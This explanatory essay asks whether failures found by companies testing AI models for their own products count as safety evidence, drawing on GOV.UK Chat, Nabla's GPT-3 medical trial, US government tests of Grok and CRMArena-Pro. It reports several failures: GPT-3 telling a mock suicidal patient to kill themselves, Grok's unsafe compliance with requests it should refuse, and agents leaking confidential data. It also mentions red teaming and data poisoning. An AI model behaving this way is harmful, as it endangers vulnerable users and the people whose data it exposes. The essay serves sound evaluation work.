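# Should failures that companies find when testing an AI model for their own product count as safety evidence?

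## The companies that build on foundation models and how they test them

A foundation model is a general AI model on which many different products can run. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models are examples. European Union law calls such a model a general-purpose AI model. The company that trains it and supplies it to others is the developer. Training one takes money and expertise that few organisations have, so a bank or a government office that wants an AI product usually pays for access to a developer's model and builds its own software around it. An organisation that does this is an integrator. (The EU's term, "downstream provider", is a little wider, because it also covers firms that integrate a model of their own.)

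Companies that build on foundation models, or integrators, normally test a model on the intended task before they launch a product. For the integrator this is pre-deployment testing, although the model itself may have been on the market for months. Sometimes the model fails badly, as OpenAI's GPT-3 did when the French health company Nabla tried it on medical tasks in 2020. Should such a failure count as evidence about the model's safety, and not only about the planned product? If so, how much can anyone conclude from it, given that most such failures stay private and the published ones tend to be the striking ones?

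### From developer to user

GOV.UK Chat is a chatbot that answers questions about tax, benefits, visas and other public services in Britain. DSIT, the British ministry for science and technology, published a technical record in October 2025 that shows who supplies each part. Anthropic trained the language model, Claude Sonnet 4, and Amazon hosts it. The Government Digital Service, which runs the government's website, wrote the software around the model, and the public uses the chatbot in a phone app. Anthropic's engineers also advised the team on how to use the model, so Anthropic was more involved in this product than in most others built on its models.

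When somebody types a question, the software rejects it if it contains a phone number, an email address or a card number. Otherwise, Claude classifies it as a greeting, a request for personal advice, or a genuine question about public services. For a genuine question, a search system finds relevant passages in about 100,000 pages of official guidance, and Claude writes an answer from them, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. A language model then checks the draft for tone, quality and unwanted advice, and the user sees the answer only if it passes.

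The integrator controls nearly all of this except the model. It writes the prompt, the standing instructions sent to the model with every question. It chooses the documents, the filters before and after the answer, and any tools (other programs that the model may call). It can usually also change a few settings, such as the "temperature", which controls how random the choice of words is. This arrangement seems typical. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) studied 20 teams that run AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps, in *Measuring Agents in Production*. Seventeen of the teams used closed models, whose inner workings the developer keeps private, and 14 used models without further training.

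The integrator cannot see how the model was made. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 developers on how much they disclose. The average was 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier, and training data was among the topics on which companies disclosed least. Developers publish many test results, but often without enough detail for an outsider to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. An integrator that sees a high published score therefore cannot tell whether the model is good at the task or was trained on the test questions, which is one reason to run its own tests.

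### How an integrator tests a model

Testing starts with deciding what would count as a failure. In *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), the Government Digital Service listed six criteria. Answers should stick to the retrieved guidance, address the question, and be factually accurate, complete, and consistent from one occasion to the next. The sixth criterion, "reputational safety", covers inappropriate or inaccurate output that would embarrass the government. These criteria are for a government chatbot and were not designed to establish whether Claude is safe in general.

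The model's job can be much narrower. GitHub's *How to evaluate LLMs before production* describes tests of a language model for "secret scanning", a service that searches code for passwords and keys left there by mistake. The service raised too many false alarms, and GitHub wanted to know whether a model could remove them without dismissing too many real leaks.

The next step is to build a test set. The GOV.UK Chat team wrote questions and paired each with an ideal answer, then made a second set to check whether the model sorts questions correctly. According to DSIT, neither set is public, so outsiders cannot rerun the tests. A good test set also has to be as messy as real use. In GitHub's case, the model sometimes judged the wrong piece of code because a nearby item had a more suspicious name, and GitHub notes that this failure is easy to miss if each example contains only one candidate.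 Of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues studied, 15 had no fixed set of tasks with expected outputs. They relied instead on user feedback, monitoring the live product and comparing how different versions performed with real users.

A person or a model then has to grade the outputs. The GOV.UK Chat team uses a second language model for routine comparisons and human experts for closer review. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that people scored 1,084 pairs of questions and answers in the first public pilot. Accuracy rose from 76% at the earliest measurement to 90%. An answer counts as accurate only if it meets every standard for published guidance. Answers graded inaccurate often deal with part of the question, so it would be wrong to treat the remaining 10% as dangerous falsehoods.

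Model judges make mistakes too, so GitHub treats the judge's verdict as one more prediction and sends unclear or high-stakes cases to people. As well as using graded questions, teams usually do some red teaming, in which testers try to make the system misbehave. The GOV.UK Chat team did this with the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests AI models.

Once an integrator has a test set and a way of grading, it can compare models. The GOV.UK Chat team tried a range of them, including open-source ones, and chose for accuracy among those that answered fast enough. GitHub runs more than 4,000 automatic tests for its programming assistant, Copilot. In one group of tests, engineers break about 100 working codebases and see whether the candidate model can repair them. In its secret-scanning work, GitHub changed one major thing at a time, because a team that swaps the model and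 rewrites the prompt together cannot tell which change made the difference.

Finally, the integrator decides whether to ship the product, add safeguards and test again, or drop the model. GitHub decided in advance that a version of its secret scanning could not go forward if it missed more real leaks than a fixed limit allowed, however many false alarms it removed. The version that GitHub took to live trials cut false alarms by 95% on the test data and stayed within the limit.

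In July 2024, when GOV.UK Chat still used OpenAI's models, red teaming exposed several problems that the team did not believe it could solve by rewriting the prompt. The Government Digital Service's *Output guardrails* (2024) describes the fix, a separate request to GPT-4o that checked every answer before the user saw it. This filter protected the product but did not change the underlying model, so another company using that model without such a filter might still have had the same problems. In 2026, the team began opening the chatbot to everyone who uses the app, after two pilots in which the safeguards stopped all 508 attempts to trick it into giving harmful or inappropriate answers.

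### How thorough ordinary testing is

GitHub and the British government have specialist staff and chose to describe their work in public. Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) studied a broader group in *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*. A "downstream developer" here is an engineer who builds software on somebody else's model, which in practice is an integrator's work. They interviewed 16 such engineers for about an hour each and surveyed 86 practitioners. They also sorted 874 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near-harms from AI systems in use, by type of failure. The study covers ready-made models of all kinds, including image recognition models, and few of the products could kill or injure someone if they failed.

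Thirteen of the 16 interviewees raised harmful, biased or inappropriate output as a concern, and 78% of survey respondents rated it very or extremely important. Fourteen interviewees described testing the model's safety, but their methods varied. One picked some questions at random and checked whether the answers were safe, while others combined automatic measures with human review of real data. Only five mentioned studying information about a model's risks, and eight relied on model suppliers to follow good safety practice. One interviewee said, "There is no metric to decide if the model is safe enough."

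The survey's two highest-rated obstacles, with an average agreement of 4.26 out of 5, were too few people and poor documentation of the models. Depending on the type of risk, between 24% and 34% of the engineers surveyed also gave low priority to their own documentation. If nobody records a failure, people who weren't involved in the testing can't use it as safety evidence.

The comparison with the incident database suggests that integrators' tests may cover irresponsible or unintended use least well. Such use, which includes relying on a system's output with no human check, played a part in 31% of the incidents. Survey respondents rated it the least important of eight concerns (though still 4.21 out of 5), and they tested for misuse less often than for bad model behaviour. Gao and colleagues do not link the incidents directly to the survey answers, because the incidents involve other people's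 systems. The engineers also reported on their own habits. The researchers contacted 667 people through the model-sharing site Hugging Face and interviewed 13; if those who agreed care more about safety than those who did not, testing in general is somewhat worse than the study indicates.

*Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) reports similar findings from separate interviews with 19 people who build products on language models. Twelve began with "vibe checks", informal trials judged by gut feeling. Fifteen brought in subject experts, such as lawyers to check legal answers. Six described documenting and sharing their evaluation methods. Several interviewees considered the informal trials indispensable, but such trials leave little that a third party could examine.

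### What developers and outside evaluators test for

A developer also tests its model before release, but to decide whether the model is safe to release at all, when it can only partly foresee how customers will use it. Outside evaluators whom the developer invites or pays help answer the same question, and they tend to look for severe dangers that do not depend on any one product. The AI Security Institute, for instance, measures how well models perform at hacking and at tasks in biology and chemistry. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, describes the aim in CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards 'improving' as systems advance* as working with developers to find vulnerabilities and "fix them before they are widely used". Whittaker reports in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* that Anthropic and OpenAI have both worked voluntarily with the institute and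 its American counterpart. Wan and colleagues found that not every developer gives outsiders access before release.

A model can pass these tests and still fail an integrator's. For example, one that reliably refuses to help make a weapon may still give a made-up deadline for a tax return. The AI Security Institute has done both kinds of testing, because it also tried to break GOV.UK Chat. That chatbot included filters and retrieved documents, so a good result applied to the whole system.

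One reason to listen to integrators is that they use models in settings that release tests leave out. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a shared system for reporting AI flaws, argues that developers cannot identify all the critical flaws in their systems, particularly when customers use them in settings that nobody considered during development.

### Findings, flaws and incidents

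People who report AI failures use several words that overlap. The definitions of the last four terms below follow Longpre and colleagues.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Adverse finding | A test result showing that the model failed. ("Negative finding" is ambiguous, since in medicine it can mean that the test found nothing.) |
| Flaw | Conditions or behaviour that allow a breach of a safety, security or similar policy, written or implied, whether or not harm has followed |
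| Hazard | A set of conditions that may lead to an incident; the safety engineer's word |
| Vulnerability | The same idea in the vocabulary of security specialists, who use it for threats to software |
| Incident | A real event that has resulted in harm, loss or a breach of policy |

In the red-team exercise of July 2024, testers got GOV.UK Chat to give answers that the team considered unacceptable, which counts as an adverse finding. The behaviour was a flaw because it allowed the chatbot to break the rules on what it may say. It was also a hazard because a launch without the new filter could have exposed the public to such answers. There was no incident, since the answers came up in a test and no citizen had read or acted on them. If the same flaw had led the live chatbot to tell someone the wrong deadline, and that person had missed a payment as a result, that would have been an incident.

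Pilots with real users are harder to classify. GPSJ, a magazine for the British public sector, quotes the government's account of early trials, which mentions "a few cases of hallucination", meaning false statements that a model presents as fact. If one of those answers went to a member of the public, it broke the site's standard of accuracy. Under the definition above, a breach of policy in real use counts as an incident, even if the reader noticed the mistake and came to no harm.

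## What integrators have found before launch, and how it became known

The faults that testers found in GOV.UK Chat are public because the team chose to write about them. Other failures became public through a company's website, leaks to a newspaper, a research paper and a lost government contract. Two cases offer enough detail to follow from the first test to the aftermath. The French company Nabla tried out GPT-3 in 2020, and several parts of the US government have tested Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, since 2024.

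### Nabla's trial of GPT-3

In 2020, Nabla, a healthcare technology company in Paris, tested how well GPT-3 handled medical work. GPT-3 was then the most complex language model anyone had trained. It could attempt a new task after seeing a few examples, and people were already using it to build websites and draft simple financial reports. Nabla published the results on its website that October in *Doctor GPT-3*, by Riera (a machine learning engineer), Rousseau (a cardiovascular doctor) and Baudelaire (a product manager).

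OpenAI's guidelines advised against medical use, classing healthcare as "high stakes" because people rely on medical information for life-or-death decisions, and diagnosis as an "unsupported use" of the model. Riera and colleagues quoted both warnings but still tested the model for medical use, with invented scenarios and no patients. The Register's *Researchers made an OpenAI GPT-3 medical chatbot as an experiment* (2020) notes that Nabla did not intend the chatbot for production. Nabla had no finished product to launch, so this was an earlier and looser kind of test than GOV.UK Chat's.

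The team tried six tasks, roughly in order of medical sensitivity. The least sensitive was booking an appointment. GPT-3 seemed able to do this at first, but after a few messages it offered 7pm, even though the patient had set a limit of 6pm. For the second task, the team gave GPT-3 a four-page table of insurance benefits and asked about copays, the fixed amounts a patient pays towards an examination. The table listed $10 for an X-ray and $20 for an MRI. GPT-3 found the figure for the X-ray but could not add up the copays for several examinations.

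The third task was mental health support, which Riera and colleagues thought was probably one of the best uses for GPT-3 in healthcare. They pointed out that Eliza, a chatbot from 1966, had already seemed human by following simple rules. Eliza's makers could be certain that it would never produce a harmful reply because its rules fully determined what it said, but GPT-3 came with no such guarantee. AI News' *Medical chatbot using OpenAI's GPT-3 told a fake patient to kill themselves* (2020) gives the exchange in full. The mock patient wrote that they felt very bad and wanted to kill themselves, and GPT-3 said it was sorry and could help. When the patient then asked whether they should do it, GPT-3 answered, "I think you should." In another conversation, it suggested recycling as a way to relieve stress.

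The remaining tasks were closer to a doctor's own work. When GPT-3 summarised medical documents, it oversimplified them dangerously and had trouble connecting causes with consequences. Its answers to medical questions, for instance about drug doses, were fluent but often wrong, and it gave physicians no references to check. Riera and colleagues worried that a tired doctor in an emergency department might trust such an answer. In diagnosis, the most sensitive task, GPT-3 ignored a young girl's fever, which pointed to ethmoiditis (an infection of the sinuses between the eyes), and mentioned a rash that she did not have. In a second diagnostic test it missed a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung that can kill. The Register also mentions that GPT-3 told a mock patient who was struggling to breathe to stretch, which may be the same case.

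The results depended heavily on the wording of the question and the model's settings. The same question in different words could produce a very different answer. At a high temperature of 0.9, GPT-3 gave two contradictory answers to the same input, whereas at 0 it always gave the same one. GPT-3 also came across as warmer and more empathetic when the team turned on settings that discourage repetition, though they had expected these to be a bad idea in medicine, where repetition can help a patient understand.

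Riera and colleagues gave no number of trials for any of the six tasks. They presented selected examples and did not state in their text what temperature GPT-3 was set to when it encouraged the mock patient to commit suicide. Readers cannot tell whether the model would have done so in half of such conversations or in one in a thousand.

The team concluded that GPT-3 was nowhere near ready to help in healthcare, because it could be right but also "very wrong". The one exception was that GPT-3 seemed "quite ready" to chat with doctors at the end of a hard day to relieve burnout.

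### How the Nabla test travelled

The press quickly took up the story. The Register, AI News and Boing Boing all featured the suicide exchange in their headlines, with Boing Boing's reading *GPT-3 medical chatbot tells suicidal test patient to kill themselves*. The newsletter The Batch instead focused on weak medical reasoning in its article, *GPT-3 Is No MD*, and that focus fits the six tasks as a whole much better.

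The articles were more balanced than their headlines. The Register and AI News both covered the booking and insurance failures and reported OpenAI's warning about medical use. But The Register merged the patient's two messages into one question and left out GPT-3's first, sympathetic reply, making the failure look simpler than it was. In the original exchange, GPT-3 offered help to someone who had just said they wanted to die, and its next answer made that offer sound sinister. The Register could not reach Nabla for further comment.

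The test then entered the AI Incident Database, the public collection that Gao and colleagues used in their study of engineers. The entry, *Incident 287*, describes a healthcare firm that found GPT-3 "unviable and risky" for medical work. By the definitions in the previous section, this was an adverse finding, not an incident, because nobody used the chatbot for care. The Japanese version of the entry records the system as deployed by "none" but lists "Nabla customers" as the people it allegedly harmed. According to the database's page on Nabla, the editors have since downgraded the entry to an "issue" because it does not meet their current criteria for inclusion. Incident counts made before that change would have included this test.

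Lechner, Lahnala and colleagues (2023) later found similar problems to Nabla's when they examined medical question-answering with models based on GPT-3. They set out a procedure for writing patient questions by hand that would expose the most dangerous weaknesses, and found that the models failed to respond adequately. Because they published the procedure, other researchers could apply it to newer models, which nobody could do with Nabla's selected conversations. GPT-3 is several generations out of date, so neither result is a guide to how a current model would answer a suicidal patient.

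Nabla kept working with language models. In 2020, Riera and colleagues predicted that better models would help with "automatic consultation summaries". After ChatGPT appeared, a news article reposted on the blog Ethical Psychology described Nabla testing a system that listens to a doctor and patient talking and summarises the conversation. This use is much safer than diagnosis because the doctor was in the room and can correct the summary.

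### The General Services Administration's tests of Grok

The General Services Administration (GSA) buys technology on behalf of other US federal agencies. In August 2025 it launched USAi, a platform on which federal employees can try models from several developers. The GSA trains none of these models, so it is an integrator for this platform. Its tests also matter to many other organisations. *What do agencies get now that USAi isn't free?* (Bracken, 2026) quotes a GSA official who recommends the platform to agencies partly because the GSA handles acquisition and testing for them.

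Grok already had a bad reputation when USAi launched. In July 2025, it had produced antisemitic and pro-Hitler posts on X after somebody apparently added a line to its standing instructions, or system prompt, telling it to "not shy away" from certain claims. The line later disappeared. Anyone thinking of using Grok elsewhere would have wanted to know whether that line or the underlying model had caused the problem.

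The GSA designed its tests to help answer that question. Zach Whitman, its chief AI officer, described the method in FedScoop's *Government coders are studying whether major AI models, including Grok, output hate speech*. Testers first run a model with no system prompt to see its default behaviour, then with an ordinary system prompt, and then with a "negative" one that pushes it towards bad behaviour. The results go to a safety board, which approves or rejects a whole "family" of models, in this case Grok 3 and Grok 4 together. Whitman said the GSA was only measuring Grok at that stage and had not put it into operation.

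The GSA was also under political pressure to offer Grok. A planned deal with xAI had fallen through after the antisemitic posts. Futurism, citing Wired, quotes an email in which Josh Gruenbaum, who runs the GSA's purchasing arm, told staff that Grok "needs to go back on the schedule ASAP per the WH". The schedule is the government's list of approved vendors, and "the WH" is the White House.

In September 2025 the GSA announced an agreement under which any federal agency could buy Grok 4 for 42 cents until March 2027. An unnamed GSA official made the safety case for Grok 4 in FedScoop's *xAI strikes GSA deal for Grok after weeks of speculation*. The official said the AI safety team had tested Grok 3 and Grok 4 for systematic bias, tried to reproduce the reported failures and looked for their cause. The office of the chief data officer then decided that Grok 4 could be used within the team's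 guidelines. The official did not say how many prompts the team had used or how often Grok had failed.

Even so, the GSA did not add Grok to its own platform, USAi. When USAi launched, a GSA spokesperson had told FedScoop that a model's absence was not a final decision. After the September deal, when the GSA was helping other agencies buy Grok, Fast Company's *Trump administration has yet to implement Elon Musk's Grok* reported that internal safety testing was still under way.

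The reason became clearer on 27 February 2026, when The Wall Street Journal published *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot* (2026). A GSA team that studies AI had written a report on Grok's safety problems and circulated it to the agency's top officials. The Journal quoted its finding that the failures were not confined to unusual cases but "reflect a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations". Unsafe compliance means that the model does what a user asks when it should refuse. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that Grok remained off USAi largely because of safety concerns, and that GSA officials had been instructed to put xAI's logo on the platform. The logo appeared on the website, but the only models available were from Anthropic, Google and Meta.

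This may be compatible with the 2025 verdict, although it looks like a reversal. An "unguarded configuration" is presumably one without a protective system prompt or filters, like the first condition in Whitman's tests. Grok 4 could have done badly in that condition and still met the guidelines for use with safeguards. The later tests may also have been harder, xAI may have changed the model, or the first approval may have been too generous given the pressure to reach a deal. The quoted wording does not show which explanation is right, and it includes no failure rate to compare with the earlier results.

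Gruenbaum said on the GSA's behalf that the agency evaluates all frontier models rigorously, including xAI's, that it had "followed established procedures", and that it was determined to keep Grok "on schedule". Given his earlier email, he may have meant that Grok would stay on the list of approved vendors. He did not dispute or explain the report's finding in his statement. Musk and xAI did not respond to the Journal.

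The New Republic's *Trump Team Finally Realizes Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Is a Disaster*, drawing on the Journal's reporting, says that concerns from Ed Forst, the head of the GSA, reached the White House, and that the president's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, called a senior xAI executive. This call is the only point in the story where the finding, or some version of it, seems to have reached the developer. It did so through political channels, and no account of the call mentions test results.

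### Other government reviews of Grok

The Journal also reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) had doubts about Grok before the GSA did. The NSA conducted a classified review of several language models in November 2024, and people familiar with it said it had found security concerns with Grok that other models, such as Claude, did not share. Some parts of the Pentagon avoided Grok as a result. Comparing several models is more informative than judging one alone, because it helps separate Grok's weaknesses from those of language models in general. But the review is secret, so outsiders don't know what the concerns were or how the NSA tested for them.

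The Pentagon's AI office had declined to pursue Grok under the Biden administration. The Journal's sources said its reasons included weak safeguards, training data that was hard to trace, and too little red teaming by xAI. Later, the Pentagon's team for responsible AI sent memos about Grok's safety up the chain of command. Matthew Johnson, who led that team, left in February 2026, in part because he felt safety had become an afterthought. Reviewers also told the Journal that recent tests had found Grok more susceptible than other models to "data poisoning", in which manipulated or inaccurate data corrupts the data a system relies on.

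Officials did judge Grok good at imitating an adversary, which is useful in war games. A tendency to comply with almost any request might even help there, but it would be a serious fault in a general assistant for civil servants.

The public learned all of this from unnamed people, who chose what to pass on. The accounts come from several agencies and broadly agree, so it is unlikely that one disgruntled official invented the problem. But they appeared during a bitter dispute over which developers the Pentagon should work with, and some of the sources may have favored one side.

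### What happened to Grok afterwards

The advocacy group Public Citizen responded to the leaked findings with *Federal Officials Are Right to Warn About Grok Safety*, published on the same day as the Journal's story. The group had already organised three letters asking the White House budget office to keep Grok out of government. In March 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, asking for a summary of the concerns in the GSA and NSA analyses, an account of what the Pentagon had done about each one, and details of any testing of its own. Her letter relied on press reports to describe both analyses, which suggests that even a senator could learn little about them directly.

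In May, Reuters' *Grok falls flat in Washington, undercutting SpaceX's AI growth story* (2026) looked at how far federal agencies had adopted Grok. The government's inventory for 2025 contained more than 400 uses of AI that named a vendor. Three of them involved xAI or Grok, compared with 234 for OpenAI's technology, 33 for Google's and 26 for Anthropic's. The inventory covers a year that ended before the leak, so Grok's low count is not evidence of the GSA report's effect. Agencies had also been able to buy Grok through the GSA for only the last few months of that year. Many entries left the vendor blank, and the inventory leaves out the Pentagon. One Pentagon source attributed the lack of interest to Grok being "just not the best model out there".

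Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that xAI, Google and Microsoft signed agreements in May that let federal officials examine the security implications of models before they reach the market. OpenAI and Anthropic already had such agreements.

The military went ahead with Grok, which became available on 31 August 2026 on GenAI.mil, a platform the Pentagon created for more than three million service members, civilian staff and contractors. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Grok had cleared "Impact Level 5", which permits its use with sensitive but unclassified information. That clearance concerns the security of the systems that store and process the data, not whether Grok still complies with requests it should refuse, which was the GSA's complaint. xAI may have fixed the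 problem by then, or the Pentagon may have added its own safeguards, but the clearance is not evidence of either.

### Shorter cases

In April 2026, the Department of Veterans Affairs rejected xAI's bid to supply it with a product based on Grok. One person familiar with the matter told Reuters that the chatbot had not met the department's requirements. The department did not directly address questions about its use of Grok, and it is not known whether those requirements concerned safety, accuracy, data security or something else. The rejection is therefore weak evidence about the model, although it was probably a more decisive outcome for xAI than anything the GSA did.

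The Energy Department's pilot of Grok became known through the department's AI inventory. Staff at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, whose work includes nuclear weapons safety, were using the model to answer questions, summarise material and draft documents. In *The Trump Administration's Grok Dilemma*, Branch (2026) noted that the inventory listed pre-deployment testing as still "in-progress". Branch, who works for Public Citizen, argues that the department was putting use ahead of safety. The entry supports a narrower point, that the pilot began before testing had finished. But a small pilot is often part of the testing, and the inventory described this one as limited. The entry shows that testing was under way but gives no results.

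Salesforce sells customer relationship management (CRM) software, which companies use to keep track of customers and sales, and builds AI agents that work with it. Its researchers published their findings in a paper, *CRMArena-Pro* (Huang, Prabhakar, Thorat and colleagues, 2025). They created a simulated business with realistic, interconnected data and a set of expert-checked tasks, then measured how often agents running on different language models completed them.

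Leading agents succeeded only about 58% of the time when a task took a single exchange. The rate fell to about 35% in conversations over several turns, where the agent often had to ask for missing information. The best agents did much better at routine workflows, with more than 83% success in single exchanges. The agents also did not reliably recognise confidential information they ought to withhold. Instructions to protect it helped, but often made the agents worse at the task itself.

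That last result is the most useful one for a company planning a product, because it shows that an obvious fix, adding a line about confidentiality to the prompt, may make the agent refuse or fail legitimate requests. The figures describe models from the first half of 2025, and current agents are much more capable, but the tasks are still available for testing them. *ERPBench* (2026), a later test of AI agents in business decisions, cites the paper and lists it as published in a machine learning journal.

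Huang and colleagues designed CRMArena-Pro to measure models in general, whereas the other cases were trials of particular products. That probably made publication easier, since the paper exposed no customer's data and no unfinished product. It also means that the success rates come from an invented company, so a real integrator, with its own records and safeguards, could see better or worse results.

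The Government Digital Service, a public body, wrote about both the red-team findings and the fix for its own product, GOV.UK Chat. Readers can therefore follow the problem from discovery to repair, which they cannot do in any of the Grok cases. But they cannot tell how much of the improvement came from the filter, because the team also moved from OpenAI's models to Anthropic's between the first finding and the launch.

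The cases compare as follows.

| Case | Route to publicity | Number of trials or failure rate | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nabla and GPT-3, 2020 | Company's own website, then the press | None | Nabla judged GPT-3 unfit for medical use; it later tested a system that summarises consultations |
| GSA and Grok, 2025–26 | Official statements, then a leaked internal report | None in the official's account or the quoted finding | Grok stayed off USAi as of February 2026, but agencies could still buy it |
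| NSA and Grok, 2024 | Leak about a classified review | None | Some parts of the Pentagon avoided Grok; the military adopted it in 2026 |
| Veterans Affairs and Grok, 2026 | One unnamed source | None | xAI lost the bid |
| Salesforce's CRMArena-Pro, 2025 | Research paper | Success rates on a set of tasks | Other researchers cite it |
| GOV.UK Chat, 2024–26 | Public body's own reports | 508 attempts at misuse in the pilots | The team added a filter and later began a full launch |

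## What a failed product test is evidence of

Nabla's published conversations prove that GPT-3 could encourage a suicidal patient to die. They do not show how often it would have done so, whether another model would have done better, or whether GPT-3 was unsafe for the uses that OpenAI supported. The same result can be conclusive for one claim and nearly worthless for another, so we first need to define evidence.

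### The likelihood ratio

A result supports a claim if the result is more probable when the claim is true than when it is false. Dividing the one probability by the other gives the likelihood ratio:

*likelihood ratio = probability of the result if the claim is true ÷ probability of the result if the claim is false*

A ratio above 1 supports the claim, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of 1 means the result is irrelevant. Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a model is unreliable about drug doses. It has a test question that unreliable models get wrong 60% of the time and reliable ones 3% of the time. A wrong answer then has a ratio of 20 (60% divided by 3%). If the question is so badly worded that reliable models fail it half the time, the ratio drops to 1.2, and a wrong answer is hardly evidence.

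The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Likelihood Ratios, Likelihoodism, and the Law of Likelihood* calls the rule behind this the "law of likelihood". Only the ratio of the two probabilities matters, not their absolute size. A bizarre transcript may be equally improbable whether the model is safe or unsafe, and then its strangeness isn't evidence either way. The ratio also doesn't account for how plausible the claim was to begin with. If the hospital had put the chance that the model was unreliable at 1%, a ratio of 20 would raise it to about 17%.

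Some statisticians reject the law, including the classical school of Fisher, Neyman and Pearson. In *BREAKING THE (Royall) LAW! (of likelihood) (C)* (2014), the philosopher Deborah Mayo complains that learning one hypothesis is less likely than another gives her no evidence for or against either. She quotes Richard Royall, a prominent defender of the approach, who accepted that observations are not evidence about a single hypothesis. This matters for product tests because "the model is unsafe" has no likelihood ratio until somebody states the alternative, for instance a failure rate of one in 20 against one in 1,000. *Measurement of Statistical Evidence* (2022) discusses Ian Hacking's separate worry that a ratio of 20 may not represent the same strength of evidence in one kind of test as in another. The confidence intervals below come from the classical school, but for these simple examples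 the two approaches lead to much the same conclusions.

### Failures and passes in numbers

A failed product test most easily supports the claim that a model can fail in a given way. One genuine example refutes "it never does this", however many tests the model has passed. If a model judge flagged the failure, somebody should read the output to confirm it. The fault may also lie in the software around the model.

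A rate claim, that the model fails with a given frequency under stated conditions, requires the number of trials, which Nabla did not give. Even with that number, a small test leaves a wide range of possible failure rates. Suppose a model fails one of 20 trials. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) describes a standard method, the Clopper-Pearson interval, which is exact but tends to be wide. It contains every failure rate that the result does not rule out at a chosen level of confidence. Here the 95% interval runs from 0.13% to 24.9%, or from about one conversation in 800 to almost a quarter of them. The result is 19 times as probable if the true rate is 5% as if it is 0.1%, but only 2.3 times as probable as if it is 1%.

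A test with no failures is weaker evidence than many people assume. If a model fails at a rate *p* and the trials are independent, the probability that it passes 300 in a row is (1 − *p*)^300, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%. So 300 straight passes give a 95% upper bound of about 1% on the failure rate. Dividing three by the number of trials gives roughly the same bound. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for tests with no failures that splits the 5% between the two ends of the interval, which makes the bound slightly higher, at 1.2%.

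The 300 passes are 20 times more probable if the model never fails than if it fails 1% of the time, so they are strong evidence against a 1% rate. But they are only 1.35 times more probable if it never fails than if it fails 0.1% of the time. The table gives the same calculation for tests of other sizes.

| Trials with no failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Chance of missing a fault that occurs once in 1,000 trials | Failures a day that the bound still allows, at a million conversations |
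|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 97% | 95,000 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 74% | 9,900 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% | 1,000 |

A fault that occurs once in 1,000 conversations will occur about 1,000 times a day in a product that handles a million conversations a day. If the estimate comes from a single failure in 1,000 trials, the 95% interval runs from 25 to about 5,600 failures a day. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that test sets usually contain hundreds to thousands of queries, whereas models in use process billions a day. A fault that never appears in testing can therefore occur regularly after launch.

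These bounds also assume that the trials resemble real use. GOV.UK Chat's safeguards stopped all 508 attempts at misuse in its pilots, which would give an upper bound of 0.6% on their success rate if the attempts were independent and future attackers behaved the same way. Attackers learn from each other, so the real bound is probably looser. Results can also depend on the model's settings. Nazeri and colleagues sampled one model's answers to one prompt and saw no harmful answers at a temperature of 0.7, but four at 1.0. An integrator's clean result at 0.7 would therefore not cover a product running at 1.0.

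A third kind of claim is that one model is worse than another. Supporting it requires running the same test on both models, with more trials than people tend to expect. If model A fails one of 20 trials and model B fails none of 20, the result means very little, because if the models were equally good, a single failure would fall on A half the time. Even five failures against none is only moderately strong evidence, because five failures distributed at random among the 40 trials would all fall on the same model about 5% of the time.

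Whether a model is unsafe for a particular use depends on more than its failure rate, so a test result supports a verdict on safety only with an argument that brings in other facts. One wrong answer in 1,000 may be tolerable in a chatbot that gives a museum's opening hours but not in one that gives drug doses. It also matters how many people rely on the answers and whether anyone checks them first. The General Services Administration's finding that Grok complied unsafely in "unguarded configurations" is serious for an agency that plans to run Grok without safeguards, but less so for one with good filters.

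### How a safety case treats counter-evidence

Engineers call such an argument a safety case. The British Ministry of Defence, which uses safety cases for its equipment, defines one as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment (ASEMS, *Safety Case and Safety Case Report*, 2024). *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Carmakers and healthcare organisations have since adopted it, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind mention safety cases in their safety policies.

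A safety case divides one broad claim into narrower ones that evidence can support. A hospital might claim that its chatbot is safe for answering questions about discharge instructions. It could divide this into claims that the chatbot sticks to the patient's own documents, that it passes emergencies to a nurse, and that nurses respond in time. Each of these claims would need its own tests or records.

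*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) uses "defeater" for information that calls any part of this argument into question. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that a claim is false, such as a transcript in which the hospital's chatbot tells a patient with chest pain to rest. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the claim without showing that it is false, such as the discovery that the test questions were in the model's training data. An integrator's adverse finding can be either kind or both. If a model with an excellent published score in medicine fails simple questions from real patients, the failures rebut the claim that it answers such questions well and undercut the published score as evidence.

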